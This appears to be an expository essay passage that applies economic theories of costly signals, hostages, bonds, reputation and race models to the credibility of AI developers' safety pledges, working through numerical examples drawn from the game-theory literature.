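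One of their games can describe two developers, A and B, that must each decide whether to hold back a risky model without seeing what the other does. If both hold back, each gets 9. If both release, each gets 6. If only one releases, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. Each developer therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

Suppose A alone can publicly burn 1.5 before they choose. If A burned the money and then released its model, it would get at most 5.5, but it could get at least 6 by releasing without burning any. So if B sees A burn the money, B can conclude that A will hold back. B then holds back too, and A gets 7.5. This is more than the 7 A could get at most by releasing, so B can expect A to hold back even if A burns nothing. The option to burn money is therefore enough to get both to hold back, and each gets 9 without A burning any.

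The argument fails if B can burn money too. Both developers might then burn 1.5 and release their models anyway, each having hoped the other would burn nothing and give way. In practice both sides can usually spend money, so Ben-Porath and Dekel consider signaling future actions problematic. Signaling a type avoids this weakness because B cannot change A's type by spending money.

The temptation to break a pledge is a further obstacle. Developer A wants to hold back once it expects B to do so, but a developer that has won trust may do better by breaking its word. The expense rules out only plans that would not recoup it. When the temptation exceeds any penalty, breaking the pledge recoups more than keeping it, so the expense does not show that the developer will keep its word.

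### Burned money alongside words

Developers usually publish statements along with their spending. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) analyzes a sender that can both make statements and burn money. A version of the model that economists often use for experiments can be applied to a regulator and a developer. Only the developer knows its level of care, which is a number from 0 to 10. The regulator wants to grant an amount of freedom equal to that number, and the developer wants 1 more. Each loses the square of the distance between the amount it wants and the amount the regulator grants.

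With words alone, the regulator can learn at most whether the developer's level of care is above or below 3. If the developer can burn money, there is also an equilibrium in which it burns twice its level of care, for example 16 if the level is 8, and the regulator learns the exact level. Burning money costs every developer the same, but a developer at level 3 wants only 4 units of freedom and has little use for the 8 it could get by imitating a more careful one. A careless AI developer would probably want as much freedom as it could get. In that case, more careful developers no longer gain more from extra freedom than careless ones do, and the separation fails as it does when trust is worth 150 to the careless firm.

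*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem but confirms that burned money can reveal everything. Kartik also proves that, except in borderline cases, the ability to burn money cannot make words informative if they would be uninformative without it. Outsiders may learn something from how much a developer spends on a safety campaign, but the spending doesn't make the accompanying promises more believable if the developer's interests are too far from theirs.

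*Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports a laboratory test of the model. Senders mostly relied on free messages, which were more informative than the standard theory predicts. They burned more money as their interests moved further from the receiver's. The sums were well below what full revelation requires, but receivers still trusted messages more when they came with burned money.

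### Choosing the rule in advance

All these signals have to be expensive enough to deter imitators. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* proposes a way to avoid that expense for a state that does not yet know how much resolve it will have in a future crisis. The state commits to a rule for how much money it will burn at each level of resolve, but remains free to fight or back down. Because it cannot break the rule to bluff when the crisis comes, the smallest visible expense is enough to reveal its resolve.

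A state that is likely to be resolved does best to choose a rule under which it burns money only when it is unresolved, because it will then seldom have to burn any. This reverses the usual meaning of the expense, since an adversary that sees no spending can conclude that the state is resolved.

Laws or automated systems might hold a state to such a rule. The American DEFCON system of military alert levels is a partial precedent, since it ties perceived threats to preset measures that are costly and visible.

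A developer could try something similar before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. It could irrevocably instruct an outside auditor to make a public payment from the developer's funds if the model fails a safety test. The payment could be trivial, since the developer could not stop the auditor from making it. This would work for test results, which an auditor can check. Such a rule would be much harder to write for the developer's willingness to keep a pledge, because no auditor can measure that directly. The developer's leaders may also already know that they are unwilling, which would give them a strong reason to refuse the rule or choose one that hides their unwillingness.

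## Theory: hostages, bonds and penalties that change later incentives

Even if no auditor can measure a developer's willingness to keep a pledge, the developer can give itself a reason to keep it by arranging to lose something if it doesn't. Economists call the thing at stake a hostage or a bond. Unlike money already spent on safety, it can change the developer's incentives when the developer is later tempted to break the pledge.

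### Williamson's buyer and supplier

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) used the idea to explain how companies protect trades that require specialized investments. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) sets out the model in full. In the model, a supplier can make a product with ordinary equipment, which also serves other customers, or with special equipment that is cheaper to run but useful to only one buyer. The buyer places an order, then either takes delivery or cancels once it knows what the product is worth to it.

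Suppose the product may turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. The supplier can make it for $39 with ordinary equipment, or for $20 with special equipment that requires an unrecoverable $12 payment in advance. A single company that owned both businesses would choose the special equipment and make the product whenever it was worth more than $20. After paying for the equipment, it would gain $20 on average, compared with about $18.60 using ordinary equipment.

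If the buyer and supplier are separate companies and the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover its $12 from the orders that go through, so it must charge $40. The buyer would rather pay $39 to a supplier with ordinary equipment, so nobody uses the better technology.

Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage worth $12, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier gets its $12 back either way and can charge $32. If the product turns out to be worth $25, the buyer still takes it, because the buyer would lose $7 by buying and $12 by canceling. The buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than $20, which is when making it would be wasteful. The buyer now gains $20 on average, the same as the single company would.

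The supplier breaks even in every case, so the buyer gets the whole benefit. The buyer posts the hostage voluntarily because doing so gets it better terms. A developer might do the same if lighter regulation or more customers made it worthwhile.

### Choosing the hostage

In Williamson's model, the ideal hostage costs the buyer as much as the supplier has at risk and is worth the same amount to the supplier. If the $12 hostage were worthless to the supplier, the supplier would have to charge about $36, and the buyer would gain only about $17, less than with ordinary equipment.

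Money meets both requirements, but it gives the supplier a reason to seize it. Williamson describes suppliers who provoke a cancellation by withholding information or by doing only what the contract literally requires. A supplier might also claim to have spent $12 on special equipment when it had spent much less. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, gives the example of a farmer who takes a deposit on rice, keeps it and sells the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the farmer instead, the buyer has just as much to lose, but the farmer gains nothing by keeping the boy. Similarly, Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one as a hostage. That advice works if the hostage only has to show that the king is serious, but a holder that also needs compensation will want something it can use.

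Friedman also describes a case in which a hostage failed to secure a promise. In a 12th-century English civil war, the baron John Marshall promised to surrender a castle to King Stephen unless help arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. Marshall used the three days to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshall replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. Stephen had overestimated both how much Marshall cared about his son and how ruthless he himself would be.

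A developer's operating license has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. Suspending it would cost the developer a great deal without enriching the regulator, so the regulator has little reason to invent a breach. But suspension would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so the regulator might hesitate, as Stephen did.

Both sides can also put something at risk. Suppose two companies supply each other with a product that costs 1 to make and sells for 2, but the product is currently worth only 1.9 to each of them. A company that only bought would refuse delivery to avoid losing 0.1. If refusing also ends its own sales, it gives up a profit of 1, so it accepts delivery and comes out 0.9 ahead. Each company keeps its own special equipment, so neither holds any of the other's property that it could seize. Williamson used this reasoning to explain why rival oil companies exchange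 petroleum, a practice that had made competition authorities suspicious.

Mutual hostages protect the partners from each other. Two AI developers could use them to support an agreement to hold back risky models, but the hostages would not prevent a release if both developers later preferred it.

### How large the bond must be

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the condition for a hostage that a cheat is certain to lose. It must be worth more to the cheat than the gain from cheating. If a firm might escape the penalty, its expected loss is smaller. Write T for the temptation, B for the bond and q for the chance that someone collects it after a breach. Leaving aside any concern for safety itself, the firm keeps its pledge if

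q × B ≥ T.

The firm is indifferent between keeping and breaking its pledge when the bond multiplied by the chance of enforcement equals the temptation to break it. The examples assume that an indifferent firm keeps its word. If the temptation is 80 and the chance of enforcement is 50%, the bond must be at least 160. If rivalry raises the temptation to 400, the bond must be at least 800.

| Temptation | Bond needed if collection is certain | Bond needed with an even chance | Bond needed with a one-in-ten chance |
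|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 160 | 800 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | 4,000 |

Past safety spending appears nowhere in this condition, because it leaves the developer equally poorer whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it.

A developer that posted a bond of 160 when the temptation was 80 would expect to lose only 80 by giving in to a temptation of 400. By then it would have no reason to add to the bond, so outsiders need to set the amount in advance for the largest temptation they want it to resist. A developer certain to face a temptation of 400 would never post the 800 needed to resist it in return for trust worth 100. But it might if it saw only a one-in-twenty chance of that temptation and otherwise expected none. Keeping the pledge would then cost it 20 on average, leaving it 80 ahead. Large bonds should therefore be easiest to obtain while the temptation still looks unlikely.

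Mistakes limit how large a bond can be. If the holder also has a chance r of collecting from a developer that kept its pledge, the condition becomes (q − r) × B ≥ T. With a temptation of 80, an even chance of catching a breach (q = 0.5) and a one-in-ten chance of a wrongful claim (r = 0.1), the bond must be at least 200. An honest developer then expects to lose 20 to wrongful claims. If being trusted is worth 100 and keeping its word means giving up 80, that loss cancels its remaining gain. Raub's fuller model also puts an upper limit on the hostage's value when the giver can lose it through bad luck.

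The firm must also be able to pay. If it has only 300 left when it breaks the pledge, a promise to forfeit 800 is worth 300 at most. A deposit with a third party avoids this problem but ties up the money.

### Schelling on binding oneself

A firm can gain by making one of its own options worse. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why, using the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), Schelling's work offered a way to make American threats to defend distant interests believable, a central problem of the country's foreign policy after 1945.

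A promise reassures the other side rather than pressuring it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which helps it borrow money because lenders will deal with a company they can take to court.

Schelling also pointed out that the parties may have to tie the penalty to something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. An employer who cannot see theft might treat a specified loss of stock as proof of it. For a developer, a penalty for "releasing a model without waiting 90 days after a failed test" would work better than one for "acting irresponsibly", though the developer could then obey the wording and defeat the purpose.

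Dividing a promise into parts can also help. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever gives second may cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small donation. A developer could similarly forfeit a tenth of its bond for each missed safety deadline. Whoever holds the bond might collect a tenth even if they would be reluctant to take all of it, and outsiders would see early on whether they were willing to collect.

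### Future profits as a bond

A firm may have a lot to lose by breaking its word even if it deposits nothing. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider sellers whose customers discover quality only after buying. No court enforces the sellers' promises, but all customers learn immediately when a seller cheats, and then stop paying that seller for quality they cannot check.

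The threat of losing customers may not keep sellers honest. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns no more than it could elsewhere. It loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will cheat. Customers expect this, so they refuse to pay for high quality and nobody supplies it.

A higher price solves the problem by giving honest sellers a continuing profit that they would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

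Suppose a trusted developer earns 10 a year more than it could elsewhere, indefinitely. If it breaks its pledge, it makes a one-time extra profit but loses this income from the next year on. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the lost income is worth 200 today, so the developer keeps its pledge if the extra profit is 80 and breaks it if the extra profit is 400. If the developer discounted the future at 20 percent, perhaps because it might not survive, the lost income would be worth only 50, and it would break the pledge even for 80.

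High profits attract new competitors. In Klein and Leffler's analysis, sellers may use up the extra profits on advertising and other assets that have no value outside the firm. This spending resembles burning money, but the seller stays honest because it would otherwise lose future income, regardless of how much it spent on advertising.

Fast-food chains can create a similar bond on purpose. Klein, quoted by Williamson, explains that a chain may require each outlet's owner to rent the land from it on a short lease. If the owner cuts corners, the chain can end the lease, and the owner loses whatever part of the investment they cannot move. The owner has already spent the money, but the investment still works as a bond because a breach would destroy its remaining value. By the same test, a developer's safety laboratory is not a bond if the developer could keep using it or sell it after breaking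 its pledge.

This kind of bond is probably weaker for AI developers than in Klein and Leffler's model, where the seller cheats its own customers. A company that buys coding help from an AI developer may not care whether the developer broke a promise to pause, and the people the developer endangered may never have been its customers.

### Tied hands, sunk costs and actions that do both

Fearon compared tied hands with sunk costs in a model of states in a crisis. Leaders in the model never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then failing to respond to a challenge. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

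Tying hands has a similar advantage for a developer, which keeps its bond if it keeps its pledge, whereas it can't recover what it spends on looking careful. But just as tying hands carries a greater risk of war, a bond might hold the developer to a pause that no longer serves any purpose, for instance because a rival has already released an equally dangerous model.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilizing an army is a sunk cost and also changes the state's later incentives. The state pays for the troops whether or not it fights, but they also raise its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

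Suppose a state values a territory at 50 and its losses from fighting at 30, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two armies' combined size. With equal armies, its expected gain from war is 25, less than its losses, so it backs down. If it doubles its army, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds and its expected gain to about 33, so it fights. Slantchev found that bluffing is possible in a model where mobilizing raises the chance of winning, unlike in Fearon's model. An observer therefore cannot treat an expensive mobilization as proof of resolve.

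Some safety spending could work the same way. Suppose a developer spends 40 on a product that would earn 30 during a pause and nothing otherwise. The temptation to break a pledge to pause then falls from 80 to 50, and the bond needed with an even chance of enforcement falls from 160 to 100. The 40 doesn't affect the temptation because it has been spent whether or not the developer pauses. Buying chips that are profitable only for training more powerful models would have the opposite effect, because the developer would give up more by pausing.

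### Will anyone collect?

A bond is worth little if the holder won't collect it. Collecting can't undo a firm's broken pledge, so the holder needs another reason to do it. If the bond is cash, the money is reason enough, but a hostage that is worthless to the holder provides no such reason, which is the drawback of sending the ugly princess.

The developer can also pay the holder to cancel the bond before breaking the pledge. Suppose the temptation is 400 and a private company holds a bond of 800 that it would certainly collect if the developer broke the pledge. The developer would then keep its pledge, and the holder would get nothing. But if the developer pays the holder 100 to cancel the bond, the holder gains 100 and the developer gains 300. Both benefit, but the public, which the pledge was supposed to protect, has no say in the deal.

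Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Later theorists found that the problem is general:

- Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. If the firm and its workers can revise the contract after the competitor enters, and neither has private information, the contract is useless as a deterrent.
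- *Commitments with Third Parties* considers someone who hires an agent to bargain with an opponent under a contract that is supposed to be irrevocable. If all three can keep talking, the employer does no better than it would have done alone. To benefit, it must be able to cut off communication between itself and the agent, or between the agent and the opponent.

These results depend on easy renegotiation. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, rejects the view that real parties can renegotiate for free. Private information can also prevent renegotiation. A holder that doesn't know how much the developer would gain might demand 500 when the developer would pay at most 400, and the bond would stay in place. Dewatripont found that private information restores some of the contract's force, and *Commitment without Reputation* identifies which contracts with third parties can survive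 renegotiation in such cases.

Schelling suggested deliberately making renegotiation harder. The buyer could bet with so many people that the seller could not practically bring them all into the negotiation. Or the contracts could be held by a specialized institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. It would refuse the developer's 100 if releasing the developer once would cost it more than that in lost business from future clients.

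### Who could hold a safety hostage

Ideally, the people whom a breach would harm would hold the bond. If breaking the pledge would do the public 1,000 in expected harm, a holder that bore this harm would refuse any offer below 1,000, and the developer would offer no more than its gain of 400. If the pause had become pointless and the expected harm was only 50, the two could agree on a release for 200, and both would benefit. With such a holder, being able to renegotiate would be an advantage, because the parties would drop the pledge only when the developer's gain exceeded the expected harm.

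Millions of people cannot negotiate with a developer, so someone has to act for them. A government agency is the obvious choice, and a fine set by law is in effect a bond that the state holds. Williamson suggests a regulator for a similar purpose, to stop a utility from exploiting customers who pay in advance. But a government that wants powerful AI for its economy or army may be happy to waive the fine, and the benefits of waiving it might outweigh any reason to collect.

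Private holders have other biases. A charity that would receive the money has good reason to collect but might also allege breaches that never happened. Rival developers understand the technology best, but they would gain if a competitor were punished, whether or not it was guilty.

One remedy is to have an arbitrator rule on whether the developer broke its pledge, and to pay any forfeited bond to several hundred other recipients, each of whom would have to agree to any release. The arbitrator would receive a fixed fee regardless of the verdict, and the developer would find it hard to buy off all the recipients. The developer might still try to bribe the arbitrator or influence the appointment. The arbitrator would also need access to the developer's records, because the developer would lose the bond only if someone detected the breach.

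A bond can be large enough to deter a breach but far too small to pay for its consequences. In the running example, a bond of 160 is enough to offset a temptation of 80, even if the resulting accident would do 10,000 worth of damage. The victims would need another source of compensation.

### What posting a bond reveals

Outsiders may learn something from a firm's willingness to post a bond. Raub (2004) combined three effects of a hostage in one model: it can bind the giver, compensate the other side and signal the giver's type. Raub's later paper illustrates them with a new employee in whom an employer wants to invest. An agreement to repay the cost of training if the employee leaves early binds the employee and compensates the employer. Buying a house near the office gives the employer no compensation, but it is a signal because it is a greater disadvantage to an employee who expects other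 offers. Moving close weakens that person's bargaining position with another employer.

The model has reliable people, who cannot abuse trust, and unreliable people, who can. When posting a hostage costs both types little, both may post one, and it deters the unreliable people from abusing trust. The hostage reveals who is reliable only if posting it costs unreliable people more than reliable ones, as in Spence's model of education. Compensation matters most when things may go wrong through nobody's fault, and Raub reports that it also strongly affects trust in laboratory games.

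The careful and careless developers also differ in how much they give up by keeping the pledge. Suppose the temptation is again 30 for the careful developer and 70 for the careless one, trust is worth 100 to each, and both would certainly lose a bond of 120 by breaking the pledge. Both would then keep it, which leaves the careful developer with 70 and the careless one with 30. If legal fees and tied-up capital make the bond cost 40 to post, the careful developer still gains 30, but the careless one would lose 10, so it doesn't post the bond. Observers can therefore tell which developer is careful by who posts the bond, even though posting it costs both the same.

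If posting the bond were free, both developers would post it and keep their pledges. Outsiders could not tell which one was careful, but they would not need to know as long as the bond exceeded the gain from breaking a pledge and someone was sure to collect it after a breach.

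## Theory: dispositions that change and competition that raises the temptation

The temptation to break a pledge can outgrow the bond behind it, and the people who face that temptation may not be the ones who made the pledge. Patell and Guest examine both problems in a model of states. In their scenario, the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, and a rival state must decide whether to attack first or trust the United States to hold back. They give two reasons why an honest signal today may not be enough to justify that trust. One is a type shift, in which a country's disposition changes, for instance after a change of government. The other is a power shift, in which a country behaves differently once others can no longer punish it. Sums that look large today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer.

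The two can reinforce each other, since a government's aims may drift toward domination as domination comes within reach.

Companies can go through power shifts too. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold, a fine that would once have hurt it may no longer matter. Its leaders may also think differently about pausing a product once it is worth billions.

### When the worse type gains most from trust

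Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, sunk costs cannot separate restrained governments from aggressive ones. Suppose a war would cost the United States 40, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that the rival will attack unless it sees the United States spend a certain amount to show restraint.

A restrained government would pay up to 40, because avoiding the war saves it that much. An aggressive government would pay up to 140, because being trusted lets it avoid the war and dominate the rival later. Any expense that deters the aggressive government therefore deters the restrained one too. The result holds for other figures as long as the aggressive government values domination. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

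The same problem arises with the careless developer, which values trust at 150 because it can exploit that trust. The proof assumes that the signal costs both types the same. Spence's kind of signal could still work, but in this example it would have to cost the aggressive government at least three and a half times as much as the restrained one.

Tied hands don't separate the types in the basic model either, but they can make separation unnecessary. If breaking the commitment lowers a government's payoff by at least 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by dominating its rival, so both types make the commitment and keep it.

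### How much risk an outsider can accept

Now suppose the rival knows that the American government is restrained today but thinks it may turn aggressive before the powerful AI arrives. Write p for the chance of such a shift, c for what it costs the rival to act early, and V for what it loses if it trusts the United States and is betrayed. Trusting costs it p × V on average, so it should trust only if

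p ≤ c / V.

If acting early costs 20 and betrayal costs 100, the rival can accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

According to Patell and Guest, this rule can undermine a commitment that would work with fixed types. The rule matters only if the penalty is too small to restrain the government after the shift. If the penalty would restrain even an aggressive government, the rival can trust the United States whatever the value of p.

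The original argument covers companies only as possible suppliers of AI to the government, so applying the rule to corporate pledges extends it. Acting early might mean imposing strict rules on a developer now, for a regulator, or signing with another supplier, for a customer. Both are far less harmful than a war, which makes the acceptable risk smaller. A customer that would lose 2 by switching and 100 through a betrayal should accept at most a 2 percent risk of betrayal.

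But a customer can trust a developer for a year and then reconsider, whereas the rival in the model chooses only once between war and trust. Companies also have another advantage over states, because a developer normally has a government above it that can collect a bond, while a country that dominated all others would answer to no court.

### When a signal expires

Suppose a signal makes an outsider certain that a developer is careful today, and the outsider will accept a risk of up to 20 percent that the developer has since turned careless. Each year a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of turning careless, and a careless one stays careless. The risk after n years is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 percent after one year, 19 percent after two and 27 percent after three. If the risk builds up steadily, it passes 20 percent about six weeks into the third year, and the outsider should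 then stop relying on the signal unless the developer has renewed it.

Small changes in the assumptions considerably change how long the signal lasts. It would last more than four years with a yearly chance of 5 percent, but only one year with 20 percent. If the outsider was initially only 90 percent sure of the developer, the risk would reach 19 percent after one year instead of two.

The chance that a developer's aims change probably varies from year to year. It probably jumps when a founder leaves, a new investor gains control or another company buys the firm. An outsider who can see such events should reassess the developer whenever they happen. If aims drift as the prize gets closer, the chance may also be highest just when the pledge is about to become expensive to keep, and a constant 10 percent a year would understate the risk at the worst time.

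### Renewing the signal or posting a bond

The developer can renew its signal by doing costly safety work again. Suppose trust is worth 50 a year to either type of developer, including any chance to exploit it that year, and a unit of safety work costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 2. Doing 25 units every year then distinguishes the two types, assuming a careless developer won't do the work just to break even. Doing 50 units every two years also distinguishes them. Both schedules cost the careful developer an average of 25 a year, but the yearly one reveals a change in disposition sooner.

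Alternatively, the developer can post a bond. Suppose it would gain 70 by breaking its pledge after turning careless, and outsiders would have a 50 percent chance of collecting the bond if it did. By the condition in the previous section, the bond must be at least 140. If tying up that money costs 5 percent a year, the developer pays 7 a year.

| | Chance of a broken pledge if the test comes at the end of year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly cost to a careful developer after the first signal |
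|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal never renewed** | 10% | 19% | 27% | 0 |
| **Signal renewed every two years** | 10% | 19% | 10% | 25 |
| **Signal renewed every year** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25 |
| **Bond of 140** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7 |

The bond looks much better in this table, mainly because the example fixes the temptation at 70. If the temptation rose to 400, the same bond would leave the full risk of 27 percent in the third year. A bond also has to be large enough for the firm the developer might become. A bond of 60 would be enough for a developer tempted by 30, but it would fail if a change of leaders raised the temptation to 70.

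Renewal works only if the developer is free to stop. If it has signed a five-year contract with auditors and cannot cancel it, it will go on paying after it turns careless, and outsiders will learn nothing new from the later payments. A budget that its leaders must approve each year is more informative, because outsiders can take a cut as a warning. But the warning may not come in time. A developer that has turned careless and expects to gain 400 by breaking its pledge this year will spend 50 to keep up appearances until it does.

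Bonds raise the question of when the developer gets its money back. Patell and Guest point out that a state could wait for an escrow account to pay out and then break its word the next day. They suggest indefinitely keeping AI chips in another country, where the owner could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. For a developer, the simplest equivalent is a deposit that stays in place as long as the pledge does.

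Another proposal is to increase the amount in escrow as the economy grows, so that it doesn't become trivial. A developer could get a similar effect by depositing its own shares, since the success that makes breaking the pledge more tempting would usually make the shares more valuable too.

A bond does not show outsiders whether the developer has changed, so they may find out only when the temptation exceeds the bond. They would get some warning if the developer also took a yearly test that it was free to refuse.

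### Reputations that fade

A developer cannot avoid these expenses forever by building up a good record if outsiders see only imperfect evidence of what it does, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) show in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. Their model has a committed type of firm, which always behaves the same way, and an opportunistic type, which imitates the committed type when doing so benefits it. Outsiders never see the firm's actions directly, only results that those actions make more or less likely.

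Suppose a developer that keeps up its safety work has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and one that neglects it has a 40 percent chance. If outsiders are 50 percent sure that the developer is doing the work, an incident lowers their confidence to 20 percent. If they are 99 percent sure, their confidence falls only to 96 percent, because they attribute the incident to bad luck. A trusted developer that skips some safety work once therefore risks almost no loss of trust.

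An opportunistic firm that cuts one corner will be tempted to cut another for the same reason, and the incidents accumulate. Cripps and colleagues prove that outsiders eventually learn that the firm is opportunistic. In the simplest equilibria, the firm cannot avoid this by resolving to behave perfectly. If outsiders expected it to behave exactly like a committed firm, they would learn nothing about its type from results, so a lapse would not hurt its reputation and it would lapse.

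The proof does not specify how long this takes, and a patient firm may profit from its reputation for many years first. The result also depends on outsiders having an imperfect view of what the firm does. If they see every action, a single lapse exposes the firm, and a reputation can last. Anyone can see whether a developer released a model during a promised pause, but few people can see how thoroughly it tested the model. A reputation for careful testing should therefore be more likely to fade than one for keeping promised pauses.

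Cripps and colleagues conclude that models of lasting reputation need something that keeps renewing outsiders' doubts. A firm whose type can change provides it.

### When nobody sees the firm change hands

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) studies competent firms, which can work hard or slack off, and inept firms, which can only do poor work. Firms occasionally leave the market, and newcomers compete to take over their reputations. Customers cannot see when this happens.

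Hidden replacements can sustain trust, as a simplified version of the model in Mailath and Samuelson (2013), *Reputations in Repeated Games*, shows. Without replacements, a hard-working firm would eventually convince customers that it was competent and then have little reason to keep working hard. Customers foresee this, so in the equilibria Mailath and Samuelson consider, the firm's reputation is worth nothing and it never works hard. If customers always fear that the firm has become incompetent, it has to keep proving that it hasn't. There is then an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, as long as effort costs the firm little enough. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, notes that there is also one in which they never do.

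If a developer has a 10 percent chance of turning careless each year, outsiders who were certain last year that it was careful are only 90 percent sure now. An incident would lower their confidence by 21 points, to 69 percent. If they were 99 percent sure, the same incident would lower it by only 3 points. The developer has more to lose from each lapse because outsiders know that it can change.

A good record still does not fully renew the signal. If the developer had no incidents, the risk that it had turned careless would be 16 percent after two years and just over 20 percent after three, compared with 19 and 27 percent without that evidence. Even with no incidents, the risk would eventually approach 30 percent. An outsider who accepts a risk of at most 20 percent would need better evidence than a lack of incidents, such as an inspection that a careless developer would be likely to fail.

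Hidden sales create a further danger. According to Wolitzky's summary of Mailath and Samuelson, competent newcomers buy middling reputations and improve them, while inept ones buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then run down. A developer with an excellent reputation for safety may therefore attract a buyer or a new chief executive who intends to use it up.

A reputation can still have value when customers see that it has been sold. *Observable Reputation Trading* models customers who notice a change of owner and may leave. In equilibrium, good new owners buy from good old owners and keep the most valuable customers, so who the buyer is matters more than the sale itself.

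Even a long record of good behavior may not make betrayal less likely. *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001) models governments that betray trust erratically and regain it only gradually. In the version that Mailath and Samuelson present, a longer good record makes a government more likely to be trustworthy, but it also makes an opportunistic government more likely to exploit the trust it has built. These effects cancel out while trust is building, so citizens face the same chance of betrayal however long the record is.

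Disposition can also depend on what a firm has already invested. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which past investment determines a firm's current quality. If customers learn about quality only through breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing to protect it, but a firm that has a breakdown stops investing because nobody would believe it had improved. Safety, too, is visible mainly through failures, so a developer that loses its reputation after an accident may become less careful, even under the same leaders.

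### When the developer stays the same and the price goes up

A developer can break its pledge without any change in its values. The careful developer in the earlier example would gain 30 by breaking its pledge but face a penalty of 50, so it keeps its word. Then a rival catches up, and a pause that would have cost a few months' sales would now lose the developer its place in the market. If breaking the pledge is now worth 80, the same people with the same concern for safety will break it.

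The signal correctly identified this developer as careful, but it didn't show whether the developer would resist a temptation of 80. Repeating the signal wouldn't help, nor would rules that keep the same leaders in charge. The developer would need a larger penalty or a way to lose less by pausing.

Outsiders who see only the broken pledge cannot easily tell whether the developer's leaders stopped caring about safety or gave in to competitive pressure. Whether the developer keeps its less demanding promises is a useful clue. If its leaders have stopped caring, it will probably also drop easy precautions, such as publishing test results. A developer that is only under pressure has reason to keep those and give up the more demanding promises. If the rival later falls behind, the pressured developer should also be willing to make the demanding promise again.

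Competition also reduces the future profits that can serve as a bond. In the earlier example, a trusted developer that broke its pledge lost future income worth 200 today. If rivals halved that income, it would lose only 100, so it would have resisted a temptation of 150 before the rivals arrived but not afterward. But customers who can switch to an equally good rival have less reason to tolerate a broken promise, so competition can also make the loss of trust faster and more complete. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers care about the pledge.

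### Voluntary commitments in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models competitive pressure as a race between two developers for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more, but a developer that cuts corners risks a disaster in which it loses everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, so careless conduct can spread even if no developer starts out careless.

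In their main example, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Suppose it also brings a 50 percent risk of disaster. The table scales the prize so that two safe developers each earn 50 for the time they spend, and omits the much smaller costs and earnings along the way.

| | Rival develops safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer develops safely** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 75 | 37.5 |

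With this speed advantage, when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, each developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. Above that range, safe development prevails without intervention. Below it, both developers earn more by cutting corners.

Punishing everyone who cuts corners would help when risk is in the middle range, but at lower risk it would hold back development that is worthwhile in the model. A regulator may not know the risk until the technology is in wide use. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge to develop safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks it is punished, so those that refuse to pledge can cut corners freely.

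In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge if the rival has pledged too, and punish a rival that cheats. A developer following this strategy cuts corners if the rival refuses to pledge, so the rival can't win easily by refusing and then racing against a safe developer. A developer that promised safety unconditionally would get 0 against a rival that cut corners.

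The sanction slows both the cheating developer and the developer that imposes it. In one case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. In another, both slow by the same amount, which brings the honest developer to a halt and lets some false pledgers survive. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, with similar results, although a weaker sanction prevents less corner-cutting in the middle range.

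Some of the model's assumptions favor voluntary pledges. It counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so its finding that cutting corners is worthwhile at low risk ignores harm to anyone else. If it counted the harm a disaster could do to the public, safe development would be preferable at much lower levels of risk. The model also assumes that a partner or institution can tell when a developer has cheated. It shows how strategies spread under chosen values and uses no data from real races.

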